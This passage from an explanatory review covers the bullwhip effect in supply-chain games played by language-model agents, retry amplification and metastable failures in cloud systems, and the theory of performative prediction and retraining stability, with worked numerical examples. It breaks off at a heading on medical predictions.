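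The ratios also vary enormously by chance. Amar played Luna's fire games twice with the same customer demand and no failed calls in either run. In one game the supplier's ratio was 8 the first time and 134 the second, a 17-fold difference. In the first round the fire barely changed Luna's average ratio at the factory, while in the second it seemed to multiply it by six. Three games per condition are far too few to rank the models or measure the effect of the fire. What did survive the rerun is that DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand more than pass-through at every company, and DeepSeek more than base-stock. (Amar ran GLM only once.)

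Long and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion. They gave the four roles in the Beer Game to language models and compared the total cost of stock and late deliveries with that of student teams at Georgia Tech. In the best set-up, the agents' average cost over a 20-week game was 652, against 3,207 for the students, a reduction of 80%. (The main text calls the model Qwen-3 4B, but the appendix lists it as Qwen2.5 3B.)

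A few very costly games raise the student average a lot. The 11 results included in it range from 696 to 8,785, with a median of 1,735. The best agents' costs were about 62% lower than the median team's. GPT-5 mini, without any help, had lower costs than the student average but higher costs than the median team.

### The agent bullwhip

The agents' costs also varied between identical games. Over 30 runs of a 25-week game with the same customer demand, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in the worst run. The Qwen model's cost averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847.

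Long and colleagues call the underlying pattern *agent bullwhip*. Researchers measure the ordinary bullwhip effect by comparing a firm's orders across the weeks of one game, whereas for agent bullwhip they compare its orders in the same week across many runs of the game. Agent bullwhip occurs if the spread between runs grows from one firm to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next within a firm. In the earlier worked chain, if the shop's agent happened to order 121 units in week 2 instead of 120, the wholesaler would order 142 instead of 140 and the distributor 184 instead of 180. Orders reaching the factory would then differ by four units between the two runs, although customers had bought the same amount in both. The spread appeared even when Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 units a week.

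A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, and the spread remained. They conclude that the real problem is the model's lack of a stable ordering rule, not randomness in its answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because a bad rule applied consistently would give the same orders in every run. Some randomness must remain after the vote, and the poor rule then amplifies it.

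They had more success with three other measures:

- **Budget caps.** A spending limit stopped agents from placing huge orders when they ran out of stock. It cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick in the 20-week game. For the Qwen model in the 25-week game, a cap of twice total customer demand cut the average by 22% and the worst case by 45%. A real firm would have to guess that total in advance.
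- **Shared demand data.** Telling every agent what customers bought that week cut costs by 7–38%, depending on the model. Five weeks of history with an analysis of volatility helped the older GPT-4o mini even more, but newer models did worse with it than with the current figure alone.
- **Further training.** The researchers trained one copy of the Qwen model on simulated games in all four roles, rewarding orders that led to lower costs. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353. Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs made the chain more expensive than no training.

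Long and colleagues say separate training failed partly because it lacked a system-wide cost signal. But the version of the shared model whose results they report also rewarded each role based on its own costs. The benefit therefore seems to come from pooling the experience of all four roles in one model, which competing firms might be unwilling to do.

### Why the two papers disagree

Amar measures the variance of orders and compares it with formulas, while Long and colleagues measure cost and compare it with students. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a retailer that sells about 12 units per period and orders 24 every other period keeps its customers supplied and pays only a little extra for storage, but its supplier receives orders of 24, 0, 24, 0. If sales are equally likely to be any whole number from 9 to 15, this ordering pattern alone gives a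 bullwhip ratio of 36.

Amar's agents filled at least 94% of customer orders in every game, but their chains usually earned less than those run by the scripted policies, so the swings probably reduced earnings. Language models may well order better than a typical student team and worse than a simple formula, but neither paper compares all three in the same game or tests the strongest current models. Both papers report that results can differ widely between identical runs. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) also found that models which avoided human-like biases in a simple one-firm ordering task performed poorly on the bullwhip effect.

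Joo and colleagues tested how agents react to a warning that a typhoon might close a port. A sensible precaution against such a risk can spread up the supply chain as false demand. In their simulation, the typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days, which would reduce an importer's supply by about 12 units. Their reference policy therefore added 6 units of stock, equal to the importer's average loss. The language-model chains ordered up to about four times as many extra units as that policy. In most of them, even the retailer and wholesaler stocked up, although neither bought directly through the port. The warning raised the average cost of every language-model chain, and the increase was significant for two of the four models. It slightly lowered the cost of the best formula. Even when the port did close, the extra stock did not measurably reduce any agent chain's costs.

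### How failed requests multiply

Computing services also send requests to one another. When somebody opens a shopping page, its server may request prices from a second service, which may query a database. If a sender gets no response within a set time, called the *timeout*, it sends the request again. The receiver counts the retry as another request.

Retries are usually a good idea. If 1% of requests fail at random, allowing three retries adds about 1% to traffic and cuts the permanent failure rate to one in 100 million. Brooker (2021) warns that engineers who watch only the everyday error rate will conclude that more retries make a system better, even though allowing more can turn a small outage into a sudden surge of retries.

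Let *p* be the chance that an attempt fails and *n* the maximum number of retries. The first attempt always happens. The second happens only if the first fails, with probability *p*, and the third only if both fail, with probability *p*². The expected number of attempts is therefore:

1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^*n* = (1 − *p*^(*n*+1))/(1 − *p*)

(Multiplying the sum by *p* and subtracting the result from the original leaves only 1 − *p*^(*n*+1), which gives the right-hand side.) With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 3, a sender makes 1.417 attempts on average.

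Retries multiply across three services in a row if each has the same failure rate and the same number of retries. For every 1,000 original requests, the first service receives 1,417. Each of those leads to an average of 1.417 attempts at the second service, which receives about 2,008, and the third receives about 2,845. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) uses this multiplier of 2.85 as its example. At a failure rate of 50%, the multiplier rises to 6.6, and most of the demand signal at the third service would not exist without retries.

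These multipliers are upper limits, because some requests fail before they reach the services further down and full queues reject new requests. When Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services, standard retries raised peak traffic by only 18–34%, even in a scenario where the formula allowed a tenfold increase. Retries still lowered the success rate in that scenario from 55.4% to 41.5%, because they took queue places and processing time from requests that might have succeeded.

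### Overload that outlasts its cause

The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but an overloaded service fails more often, which produces more retries. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Senders wait 9 seconds and retry up to three times. A surge raises the rate to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds. The rate then drops back to 9.5, but the queue is still full 600 seconds later.

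Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new one takes 9 seconds to reach the front, and by then its sender has timed out and sent another. The server works at full speed on answers nobody is waiting for. With up to four attempts per request, 9.5 requests a second can become 38. Without retries, the spare capacity of half a request a second would clear a queue of 100 in a little over three minutes.

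Engineers call this a *metastable failure*, in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that then sustains itself. Under the same ordinary demand, a queue can be short or permanently full, depending on what happened earlier. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues argue that the order in which a server handles requests contributes as much to the failure as the overload does. In their simulation, a server that could handle 35 requests per step collapsed after a large surge, even though normal traffic was only 30, because it was busy with repeats of requests it had already answered. They report that serving first attempts before retries can prevent the collapse.

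### Buying capacity for retries

Many cloud customers use *automatic scaling*, software that rents more servers when a service looks busy and gives them up when it looks quiet. If the software counts retries as demand, it can rent more servers even when the number of customers hasn't grown.

Suppose customers send 120 requests a second to a service that can handle 100. One customer request in six must fail, whatever the retry policy. If senders make up to four attempts and each attempt fails with probability *p*, a request fails only when all four attempts fail, so *p*⁴ = 1/6 and *p* is about 0.64. The service therefore accepts only 36% of the attempts it receives, and since it accepts 100 a second, it receives about 277. A scaling rule based on requests received would aim for a capacity of 277 requests a second, although 120 would be enough.

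This calculation follows a model by Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (*RetryGuard*, 2025), who also measured the effect on real cloud systems. They connected a program that scales almost instantly to a database that scales slowly, both on Amazon Web Services, and sharply increased the traffic. The database took nearly 20 minutes to catch up, while the program kept retrying rejected requests. The database settled at a capacity of 448 operations a second when it needed 383, an excess of 17%, which the paper rounds to 20%. There was no excess when they switched retries off.

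Tavori and colleagues then compared AWS's three retry policies with their own tool, RetryGuard, which turns retries off when failures stay high and turns them back on when failures subside.

| Policy | Retries per request | Requests rejected | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Legacy (default) | 2.09 | 19.8% | 10.3 |
| AWS Standard | 1.08 | 19.4% | 3.3 |
| AWS Adaptive | 0.52 | 19.6% | 1.7 |
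| RetryGuard | 0.05 | 18.8% | 1.0 |

The default policy cost about ten times as much as RetryGuard and served no more customers. Much of that money paid for programs that were waiting to retry, because AWS bills them by running time.

In a second experiment, on a four-service test application, the number of running copies of the software peaked at 616 with ordinary retries and 209 with RetryGuard. Retries averaged only 0.31 per request, too few to triple the capacity needed if they had arrived evenly. They probably came in a burst, which the scaling software then treated as lasting demand, much as the wholesaler did with the shop's order. Slightly fewer requests failed with RetryGuard (4%) than with ordinary retries (5%).

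The researchers deliberately created overloads in which one service scaled more slowly than another, so these figures don't apply to normal conditions. When they set their tool to react faster, rejections under a stable load rose from 1.0% to 5.3% because the tool sometimes blocked retries that would have worked.

### Evidence from real outages

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 failures at 11 organisations that appeared to outlast their triggers. Retries sustained more than half of them. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were of this kind. The study can't establish how often retries cause trouble in general, because it looked for typical signs of such failures in reports of serious incidents. It does show that the problem occurs in real systems and that engineers often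 have to turn traffic away to end it.

Automatic scaling can start the loop as well as respond to it. In December 2021, an automated attempt to add capacity to one AWS service caused a surge of connections that overwhelmed part of the company's internal network. Data Center Dynamics' *AWS blames major outage on automated activity* quotes the company's explanation that the resulting delays led to more connection attempts and retries, which caused persistent congestion. According to AWS statements in RCR Wireless, a hidden fault stopped the senders from waiting long enough between attempts.

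Scaling software can also mistake a fault for a lack of demand. When the network behind the messaging service Slack began losing data in January 2021, its web servers spent their time waiting for replies, so their processors were less busy. Surfing Complexity's *Slack's Jan 2021 outage* (2021) explains that the scaling software treated this as low demand and removed servers. A second rule, based on the number of waiting tasks, then triggered a rapid increase. According to BTW Media, Slack tried to add 1,200 servers in 14 minutes. Many never finished setting up but still counted towards the server limit, which kept Slack from adding working ones.

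In October 2025 a similar loop distorted the record of supply. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a fault that made a database unreachable for more than two and a half hours. Without the database, the software that manages AWS's physical servers could not renew its *leases*, the records it needs to start anything new on a server. When the database came back, the software had so many leases to renew that they timed out before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. It made no progress until engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of its machines, nearly two hours after fixing the original fault. In the meantime, customers who asked for new servers received "insufficient capacity" errors, because the software did not count a server without a lease as available.

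## Performative prediction and when retraining settles

In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt published *Performative Prediction*, which presents a general theory of models that change the data used to retrain them. It gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles, and these apply to models that predict burglaries as well as those that predict bicycle trips.

### The framework

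Ordinary machine learning treats data as coming from a fixed source. A developer picks the model with the lowest *loss* (a score for its errors) on past data and expects similar errors in future. In performative prediction, the source depends on the deployed model. The symbol *θ* stands for a model (in practice, the list of numbers that specifies it), and D(*θ*) stands for the data that deploying it would produce. The function D, called the *distribution map*, covers changes in both which cases appear in the data and how they turn out.

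A model's loss now depends on which model produced the data. Let L(*θ*, *φ*) be the average loss of model *θ* on the data that model *φ* produces. *Retraining*, also called repeated risk minimisation, means deploying a model, fitting a new one to the resulting data, deploying that one and so on:

next model = the *θ* with the lowest L(*θ*, current model)

A model *S* is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model, and a model *O* is *performatively optimal* if no model does better when each is scored on its own data:

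stable: L(*S*, *S*) ≤ L(*θ*, *S*) for every *θ*

optimal: L(*O*, *O*) ≤ L(*θ*, *θ*) for every *θ*

The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models were deployed before. This assumption fits new roads poorly, because traffic can take years to build up. Researchers have extended the theory to cover slower responses, but the main ideas are easier to follow without those extensions.

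### A stable prediction that is not the best one

Take the earlier loop with a feedback strength of 0.5 and add some random variation. A warehouse predicts that customers will want *t* units next week and stocks that many. Demand then has a mean of 100 + 0.5*t* and a variance of 10*t*, so a fuller warehouse attracts more demand but also makes it more erratic. The loss is the squared error. On average this equals the squared gap between the prediction and the mean, plus the variance. A prediction of *p*, scored on the data that *t* produces, therefore has a loss of:

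L(*p*, *t*) = (100 + 0.5*t* − *p*)² + 10*t*

An analyst who retrains can only adjust *p*, because the data have already been collected. The best *p* is the mean of those data, so the predictions rise from 100 towards 200 as before. At 200, retraining no longer changes the prediction, and the loss equals the variance, 2,000.

To find the optimal prediction, the analyst would have to score each one on its own data, which means setting *p* equal to *t*:

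L(*t*, *t*) = (100 − 0.5*t*)² + 10*t* = 1,900 + 0.25 × (*t* − 180)²

This is lowest at 180, where the loss is 1,900. Mean demand is then 190, so the prediction is 10 too low, which adds 100 to the loss. But the variance is 1,800 instead of 2,000, which more than makes up for it. An analyst who retrained from 180 would move to 190, then to 195, and end up back at 200. (If the variance didn't depend on the prediction, 200 would be both stable and optimal.)

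Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of lowering the loss. *Learning* means fitting the existing data better, and *steering* means changing the data so they are easier to predict. On the data that a prediction of 200 produces, a prediction of 180 has a loss of 2,400, so in terms of learning alone, moving from 200 to 180 is a mistake that raises the loss by 400. Steering then lowers the loss by 500, but an analyst who only retrains never sees that reduction.

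The difference can be far larger than 100. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one available, even when retraining is certain to reach it. Suppose a bus company can run up to 8 buses. Running *t* buses costs ½*t*², and each bus takes 0.75*t* in fares, because a more frequent service attracts more passengers. With 8 buses, each takes 6. If the company treats that 6 as fixed, its most profitable choice is 6 buses. Each then takes 4.5, so the company cuts back to 4.5 buses (ignoring that buses come in whole numbers), and it keeps cutting towards none as it repeats the calculation with the latest fares. Because fares per bus change with the number of buses, profit is actually 0.25*t*², which is 16 with 8 buses and zero with none.

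A company can check whether a model is stable by deploying it once and fitting another to the resulting data. Optimality is much harder to check, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, because it depends on how every other model would perform on data that nobody has collected. That helps explain why most of the theory concerns stability, even though a stable model may not be a good one.

### Why weak feedback settles

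The main theorem from 2020 gives a condition under which retraining always converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts:

*ρ* = *εβ*/*γ* < 1

The *sensitivity*, *ε*, is the most the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Movement here is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance the data points would have to shift to turn one set of data into the other. In the warehouse, raising the prediction by one unit raises demand by half a unit on average, so *ε* is about 0.5 over the relevant range.

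The *smoothness*, *β*, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For squared error, the slope is 2 × (prediction − outcome), so *β* is 2. The *curvature*, *γ*, is how quickly that slope grows as the model moves away from its best value. It is also 2 for squared error, so *ρ* is 0.5 here, the same as the feedback strength *b*.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof, and the warehouse figures show how it works. Suppose the prediction has just gone from 100 to 150, a change of 50:

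1. The data move by at most *ε* × 50 = 25.
2. At the prediction that was best for the old data, the slope of the loss was zero. On the new data it differs from zero by at most *β* × 25 = 50.
3. The slope changes by at least *γ* = 2 for each unit the prediction moves, so a move of at most 25 brings it back to zero.

The next change is therefore at most half the last one. In general, each change is at most *ρ* times the one before. If *ρ* is below 1, the changes shrink fast enough for the model to settle.

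When *ρ* is just below 1, retraining can take a long time to settle. Under the theorem, the distance from the stable model falls to 1% of its original value in at most 7 rounds at *ρ* = 0.5, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. For a platform that retrains every week, 459 rounds is nearly nine years.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The earlier loop with *b* = 1.2 doesn't meet it, but if supply is capped at 1,000 units and the signal can't exceed supply, the signal rises to 1,000 and stays there. So when *ρ* is above 1, retraining may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

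Data that the model doesn't influence also help retraining settle. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, show that such data reduce the factor in proportion to their weight. If *ρ* would otherwise be 1.2 and outside influences have a weight of at least a quarter, the factor falls to 0.9 or less and retraining no longer diverges. Crime reports from the public had a similar effect in the urn model of policing. However, the stable model changes as outside influences change, and if they change quickly, retraining may never catch up.

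### Thresholds and other breakdowns

Organisations often apply a cut-off to predictions, so a tiny change in a prediction can cause a large change in the outcome. Suppose every pupil in a school district has a 40% chance of graduating without extra help and an 80% chance with it, and the district helps anyone whose predicted chance is below 60%. If the model predicts 40%, everyone gets help and 80% graduate. Retrained on these results, the model predicts 80%, so nobody gets help and 40% graduate. The predictions keep alternating between 40% and 80% with each retraining and never settle.

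No stable prediction exists here, because any prediction below 60% leads to a graduation rate of 80% and any other leads to 40%. The 1954 argument that a public forecast can come true doesn't apply, since it requires outcomes to respond to the forecast without jumps. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite a study of schools in Wisconsin as evidence that graduation rates jump at such a cut-off. They argue that the same happens in medicine when doctors treat every patient above a certain risk. PredPol's fixed number of map squares and a video app's short list of top-scoring videos also create cut-offs.

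The example exaggerates the problem by making all the pupils identical. If pupils' predicted chances are spread out, a small change to the model moves only a few of them across the cut-off, and the data change gradually. The sensitivity may still be high, particularly if many pupils are close to the cut-off, so *ρ* can exceed 1.

The condition can also fail because of the loss. The theorem requires curvature at every data point. Farina and Perdomo note that squared loss and log loss, the two most common losses in machine learning, usually lack this curvature when a model has several parameters. At any one data point, a developer can often raise one parameter and lower another without changing the prediction, so the loss is flat in that direction. Adding a penalty on large parameters restores the curvature.

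The theorem also assumes that the developer sees all the data the model produces. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can lose its guarantee of convergence when outcomes are visible only for the cases the model accepts. For example, if a lender wrongly rejects everyone in some group, its model may stop changing even though another model would fit the full data better.

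### One stable model can be intractable to find

Retraining sometimes fails even though a stable model exists. In the earlier loop with *b* = −1.2, the signal flips between 100 and 0, but a prediction of about 45.5 is stable, since 100 − 1.2 × 45.5 is also about 45.5. An analyst who moved only halfway towards each new fit would go from 100 to 50, then 45, then 45.5.

For models with many parameters, that hope is probably false. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied cases where responses are gradual, which guarantees that a stable model exists, but *ρ* is above 1. They proved that finding even an approximately stable model is then *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of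 strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own strategy. A fast method for finding stable models would also give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

The difficulty appears even with squared-error loss and a linear response, so complicated human behaviour isn't the cause. It also starts when *ρ* is very close to 1. With parameters between 0 and 1 and a permitted error of 0.001, some hard cases have a *ρ* of at most about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a fast method exists if *ρ* is closer to 1 than that by a wide enough margin.

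They proved a second limit that doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. If a developer can learn about the response only by deploying models and refitting, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. If each extra parameter doubled the number of rounds, a model with 30 parameters would need about a billion.

These worst-case results rule out a general method that is both fast and certain to find a single stable model, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly, which most researchers doubt. The results concern problems built to be hard, so they don't show that any actual pricing or recommendation system is hard to stabilise.

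### Randomising over several models

Farina and Perdomo get around this by letting the organisation keep several models and draw one at random for each prediction. Such a *mixture* is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces.

Suppose the school district picks half its pupils at random and gives them a 60% predicted chance of graduating, and gives the rest 59%. The first half receive no help and 40% of them graduate. The second half receive help and 80% graduate. Every prediction is wrong by about 20 percentage points, but replacing them all with 60%, the best single number for these data, would hardly reduce the error, because 60% is also wrong by 20 points for both halves. The district can make the difference in error as small as it likes by moving 59% closer to 60%, but it can't remove it.

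The district could find this mixture by fitting each new model to all the data so far, instead of just the latest. If it started from a prediction of 40% and helped the pupils whenever the prediction was below 60%, the next predictions would be 80%, 60%, 53%, 60%, 56%, 60% and 57%. The mixture of all the models deployed so far gets closer to stable over time.

Farina and Perdomo proved that this works far more generally. Their argument uses *regret*, the total loss of the models an algorithm deployed minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. For many standard learning algorithms, average regret per round falls towards zero, even if the data depend on the algorithm's own choices. Each round's data come from deploying that round's model, so average regret also measures how far the mixture is from stability, apart from random variation that evens out over time.

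This proof needs no limit on how strongly or abruptly people respond. It also covers several organisations whose models jointly affect the data, such as competing navigation apps. But the guarantee applies only to a mixture of every model in the sequence, including the poor early ones, so it doesn't cover a platform that deploys just its latest model, as most presumably do.

Retraining can also require too many deployments to be practical. For a convex loss, one whose graph curves upwards or is straight, the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deployments. If the range of models and the steepness of the loss multiply to 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments. That might suit software that updates after every click, but Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times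 a year.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of deployments needed to roughly *d* × log(1/error), where *d* is the number of parameters. Each deployment shows which direction of change would lower the loss on the data collected under that model, and the algorithm uses this to discard a large part of the remaining range of models. Once the range is small enough, the algorithm calculates how often to use each model it has tried. For 10 parameters and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments, but it leaves out constants and smaller factors that could raise the figure considerably. The paper also proves that no method can do much better when the required accuracy is high.

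For a model with a million parameters, the same formula gives several million deployments. The earlier method is then the better choice, because its bound doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters.

Both methods rely on the loss being convex. This is a serious restriction, since the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters. Farina and Perdomo give an example with a non-convex loss in which every mixture is far from stable.

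### Penalising large predictions

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps the single model and the habit of retraining, but assumes that the response has a particular form. For every item, such as a video:

average outcome = *s* + *b* × prediction

Here *s* is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. For a video, it might be the viewing time that comes from the video's quality. The rest of the viewing time comes from the prominence that a high prediction brings. If *b* is above 1, ordinary retraining makes the predictions grow without limit.

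Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty of *δ* × prediction² to the squared error. Let *m* be an item's average outcome under the current model. The variance of the outcome doesn't depend on the new prediction *p*, so the analyst needs the *p* that minimises:

(*p* − *m*)² + *δp*²

The slope of this expression is 2(*p* − *m*) + 2*δp*, which is zero when *p* = *m*/(1 + *δ*). Replacing *m* with the formula for the average outcome gives the update:

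next prediction = (*s* + *b* × current prediction)/(1 + *δ*)

The penalty reduces the feedback strength from *b* to *b*/(1 + *δ*). If that is between −1 and 1, each prediction settles at *s*/(1 + *δ* − *b*). Every item has the same divisor, so the final predictions are in proportion to the stable signals. (The same update also lets an analyst estimate *b* from successive models.)

Suppose *b* is 1.2 and *δ* is 1.4. Video A has a stable signal of 6 minutes and video B only 3, but the platform starts with predictions of 1 minute for A and 20 for B:

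| Round | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, with penalty | B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 27.0 | 3.0 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 23.6 | 45.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 34.3 | 57.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Long run | no limit | no limit | 5.0 | 2.5 |

B's head start keeps it ahead forever unless the penalty is applied. With the penalty, A overtakes B in round 4 and the predictions end up in the correct ratio of two to one.

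The settled predictions are still far too low. They are 5 and 2.5 minutes, but people actually watch for 12 and 6 minutes. The platform can't correct this by multiplying every prediction by 2.4, because people would respond to the larger predictions and the feedback would return. Hardt therefore claims only that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal, meaning the relative sizes of the predictions. A platform that cares only about ranking could also rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Under the same assumptions, this rescaling works for any positive *b*, though more slowly when feedback is strong.

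The weakest assumption is that *b* is the same for every item. Suppose A has a feedback strength of 1.2, but B has an eye-catching thumbnail and a feedback strength of 1.8. With the same penalty, A still settles at 5, but B now settles at 3/(2.4 − 1.8), which is also 5. If B's feedback were any stronger, the worse video would get the higher prediction. Hardt's paper includes this case and shows that retraining still converges if the penalty is large enough, but the final predictions may no longer be proportional to the stable signals. Real feedback probably varies from item to item, as the effect of recommendations did at Netflix.

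The platform must also keep collecting data on every kind of item. Hardt allows the model to change how often each kind appears by any amount, but not to remove one entirely. The simulated restaurants that dropped out of the training data would break this rule. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match the average outcome of every item, though Hardt gives a version for simpler models trained on one data point at a time.

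### How the results fit together

Hardt's formula is compatible with the hard cases that Anagnostides and colleagues found, although both involve straight-line responses. If predictions can take any value, a computer can quickly find a stable model by solving simultaneous equations. In the hard cases, every parameter has to stay between 0 and 1, and the data for one parameter can depend on the others. The developer must then also work out which parameters end up at 0, which at 1 and which in between. With 30 parameters, there are about 200 trillion combinations. A mixture avoids this search because it isn't limited to one combination.

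The papers differ on penalties. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty large enough to force *ρ* below 1 may eliminate the stable models worth finding. The penalty did no such harm in the video example, because the only stable predictions without it are −30 minutes for A and −15 for B, which are meaningless and put the worse video first. But that depends on Hardt's assumptions. In a system that already had a sensible stable model, the same penalty would generally move the result away from it, and the new ranking might be wrong.

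When feedback is weak, a mixture offers no advantage over a single model in the end. Farina and Perdomo prove that if *ρ* is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in a mixture found by their second method gives a single stable model. This works even when *ρ* is exactly 1, where retraining can fail, and the number of deployments doesn't rise sharply as *ρ* approaches 1. In the school district, averaging fails because it gives a prediction of just under 60%, which would lead to everyone getting help and 80% graduating.

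When feedback is strong, the choice between a penalty and a mixture depends on how an organisation uses its predictions. A video platform that needs only a ranking could try a penalty, but a warehouse can't, because it would stock 5 units when customers want 12. A mixture keeps predictions right on average, but a school district using one would have to explain why it helped one pupil and not another with the same record. Most of these guarantees don't cover large neural networks. Hardt's guarantee comes closest because it concerns predictions rather than parameters, but it applies only if the network fits the average outcome for every item.

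## Why a stable and accurate system can still allocate badly

A manager whose system has settled may defend it with a simple argument: the forecasts keep coming true, so the allocation follows need. This is tempting, because an allocation based on wrong forecasts would usually be a bad one. But to get from correct forecasts to a good allocation, the manager also has to assume that:

- the recorded demand of different places or people would be in the same proportions under a different allocation;
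- forecasts that match the records can tell people who need more from people who need less;
- the people whom the allocator favours are the ones who gain most from the resource;
- the signal counts what its name suggests.

Sometimes all four assumptions hold. A council that sends out gritting lorries according to ice forecasts can't change the weather, and the icy roads are the ones that need grit, so accurate forecasts are good evidence that the lorries are going to the right places. When an allocator influences its own signal, any of the assumptions can fail, and accuracy is much weaker evidence of good allocation.

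### Two districts with perfect forecasts

Suppose districts A and B each have a baseline demand of 100 units a week when the allocator supplies nothing. The feedback strength is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. The allocator predicts that last week's signal will repeat and supplies that amount, as in the earlier numerical loop.

| Week | Signal in A | Signal in B | A's share | Forecast error, both districts |
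|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50.0% | – |
| 2 | 150 | 120 | 55.6% | 70 |
| 3 | 175 | 124 | 58.5% | 29 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 124.8 | 60.0% | 13.3 |
| 5 | 193.8 | 125.0 | 60.8% | 6.4 |
| Settled | 200 | 125 | 61.5% | 0 |

The forecasts improve every week, while the shares move further from equal. Eventually every forecast is correct, but A gets 62% of the resource even though the two districts started with the same demand.

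The manager wrongly assumes that the proportions don't depend on the allocation. That would be true if both districts had a feedback strength of 0.5. Both signals would then settle at 200, twice their baseline, and each district would still get half. Unequal baselines would also keep their proportions, since 100 and 150 would become 200 and 300. Unequal feedback can even reverse the order, as in Hardt's video example. If B's baseline were 110 instead of 100, it would be higher than A's, but B's signal would settle at 137.5, far below A's.

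B isn't short of anything in this example, because it gets 125 units and uses them all. The harm comes when the budget is limited. If the allocator has only 200 units a week and divides them in proportion to last week's signals, A ends up with about 115 and B with about 85, and the forecasts are again exactly right.

While the signals are still moving, the records contain evidence of how strong the feedback is. A's weekly increases are 50, 25 and 12.5, each half the one before, and B's are 20, 4 and 0.8, each a fifth of the one before. These ratios are the feedback strengths, and Hardt shows that an analyst can calculate them separately for each item, provided nothing else is changing. Once the signals settle, the manager's forecasts look most accurate, but the increases are zero, so the analyst can no longer calculate the ratios from the latest records.

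### Forecasts that match but don't discriminate

Statisticians call probability forecasts *calibrated* if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. This is a weak requirement, even without a feedback loop. If 100 of a town's 1,000 pensioners will need a nurse's visit this month, a forecast of 10% for every pensioner is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the nurse decide whom to visit.

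A stricter standard, *multicalibration*, requires forecasts to match outcomes within particular groups as well, such as people over 80 or people who live alone. If forecasts don't affect outcomes, multicalibration can solve the nurse's problem. Forecasts that match outcomes in every group the data can distinguish are as good as any made from those data.

That reasoning fails when forecasts affect outcomes. Perdomo showed that a forecaster can always find predictions that are multicalibrated and, for yes-or-no outcomes, performatively stable, but these predictions can still be the least accurate available. The proof uses a small abstract example, which is easier to follow when applied to a school.

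Suppose a school tells pupils their predicted chance of graduating, and this brings their actual chance close to the prediction. The graduation rate is one percentage point higher than predicted after any prediction up to 50%, and one point lower after any prediction above 50%.

| Prediction for every pupil | Pupils who graduate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
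| 51% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

No single prediction comes exactly true, but a mixture of predictions is right on average, much as in the earlier school district. If the school predicts 50% for a random half of its pupils and 51% for the rest, the average prediction is 50.5%, and 50.5% of pupils graduate. If the two predictions are close enough, the remaining mismatch is too small for any test that treats almost identical predictions almost identically to detect. Perdomo notes that an observer might conclude that the predictions had no influence and were simply very good.

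The forecasts explain none of the variation in who graduates. Their squared error of 0.25 is what the school would get by giving every pupil a 50% chance of graduating. Forecasts can therefore match the records without distinguishing between people.

Predicting 0% for everyone and predicting 100% for everyone are both performatively optimal, and each would cut the squared error by a factor of 25. But nearly every pupil fails under one prediction, while nearly every pupil graduates under the other. So a school that replaced its stable model with an optimal one might do its pupils enormous harm. Perdomo points out that developers can instead choose a loss that rewards the outcome they want, such as graduation.

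The example is artificial, since few real outcomes follow predictions almost point for point. It proves that calibration guarantees very little once forecasts affect outcomes, but it isn't evidence that calibrated forecasts are usually useless.

### Medical predictions that stay accurate and harm patients

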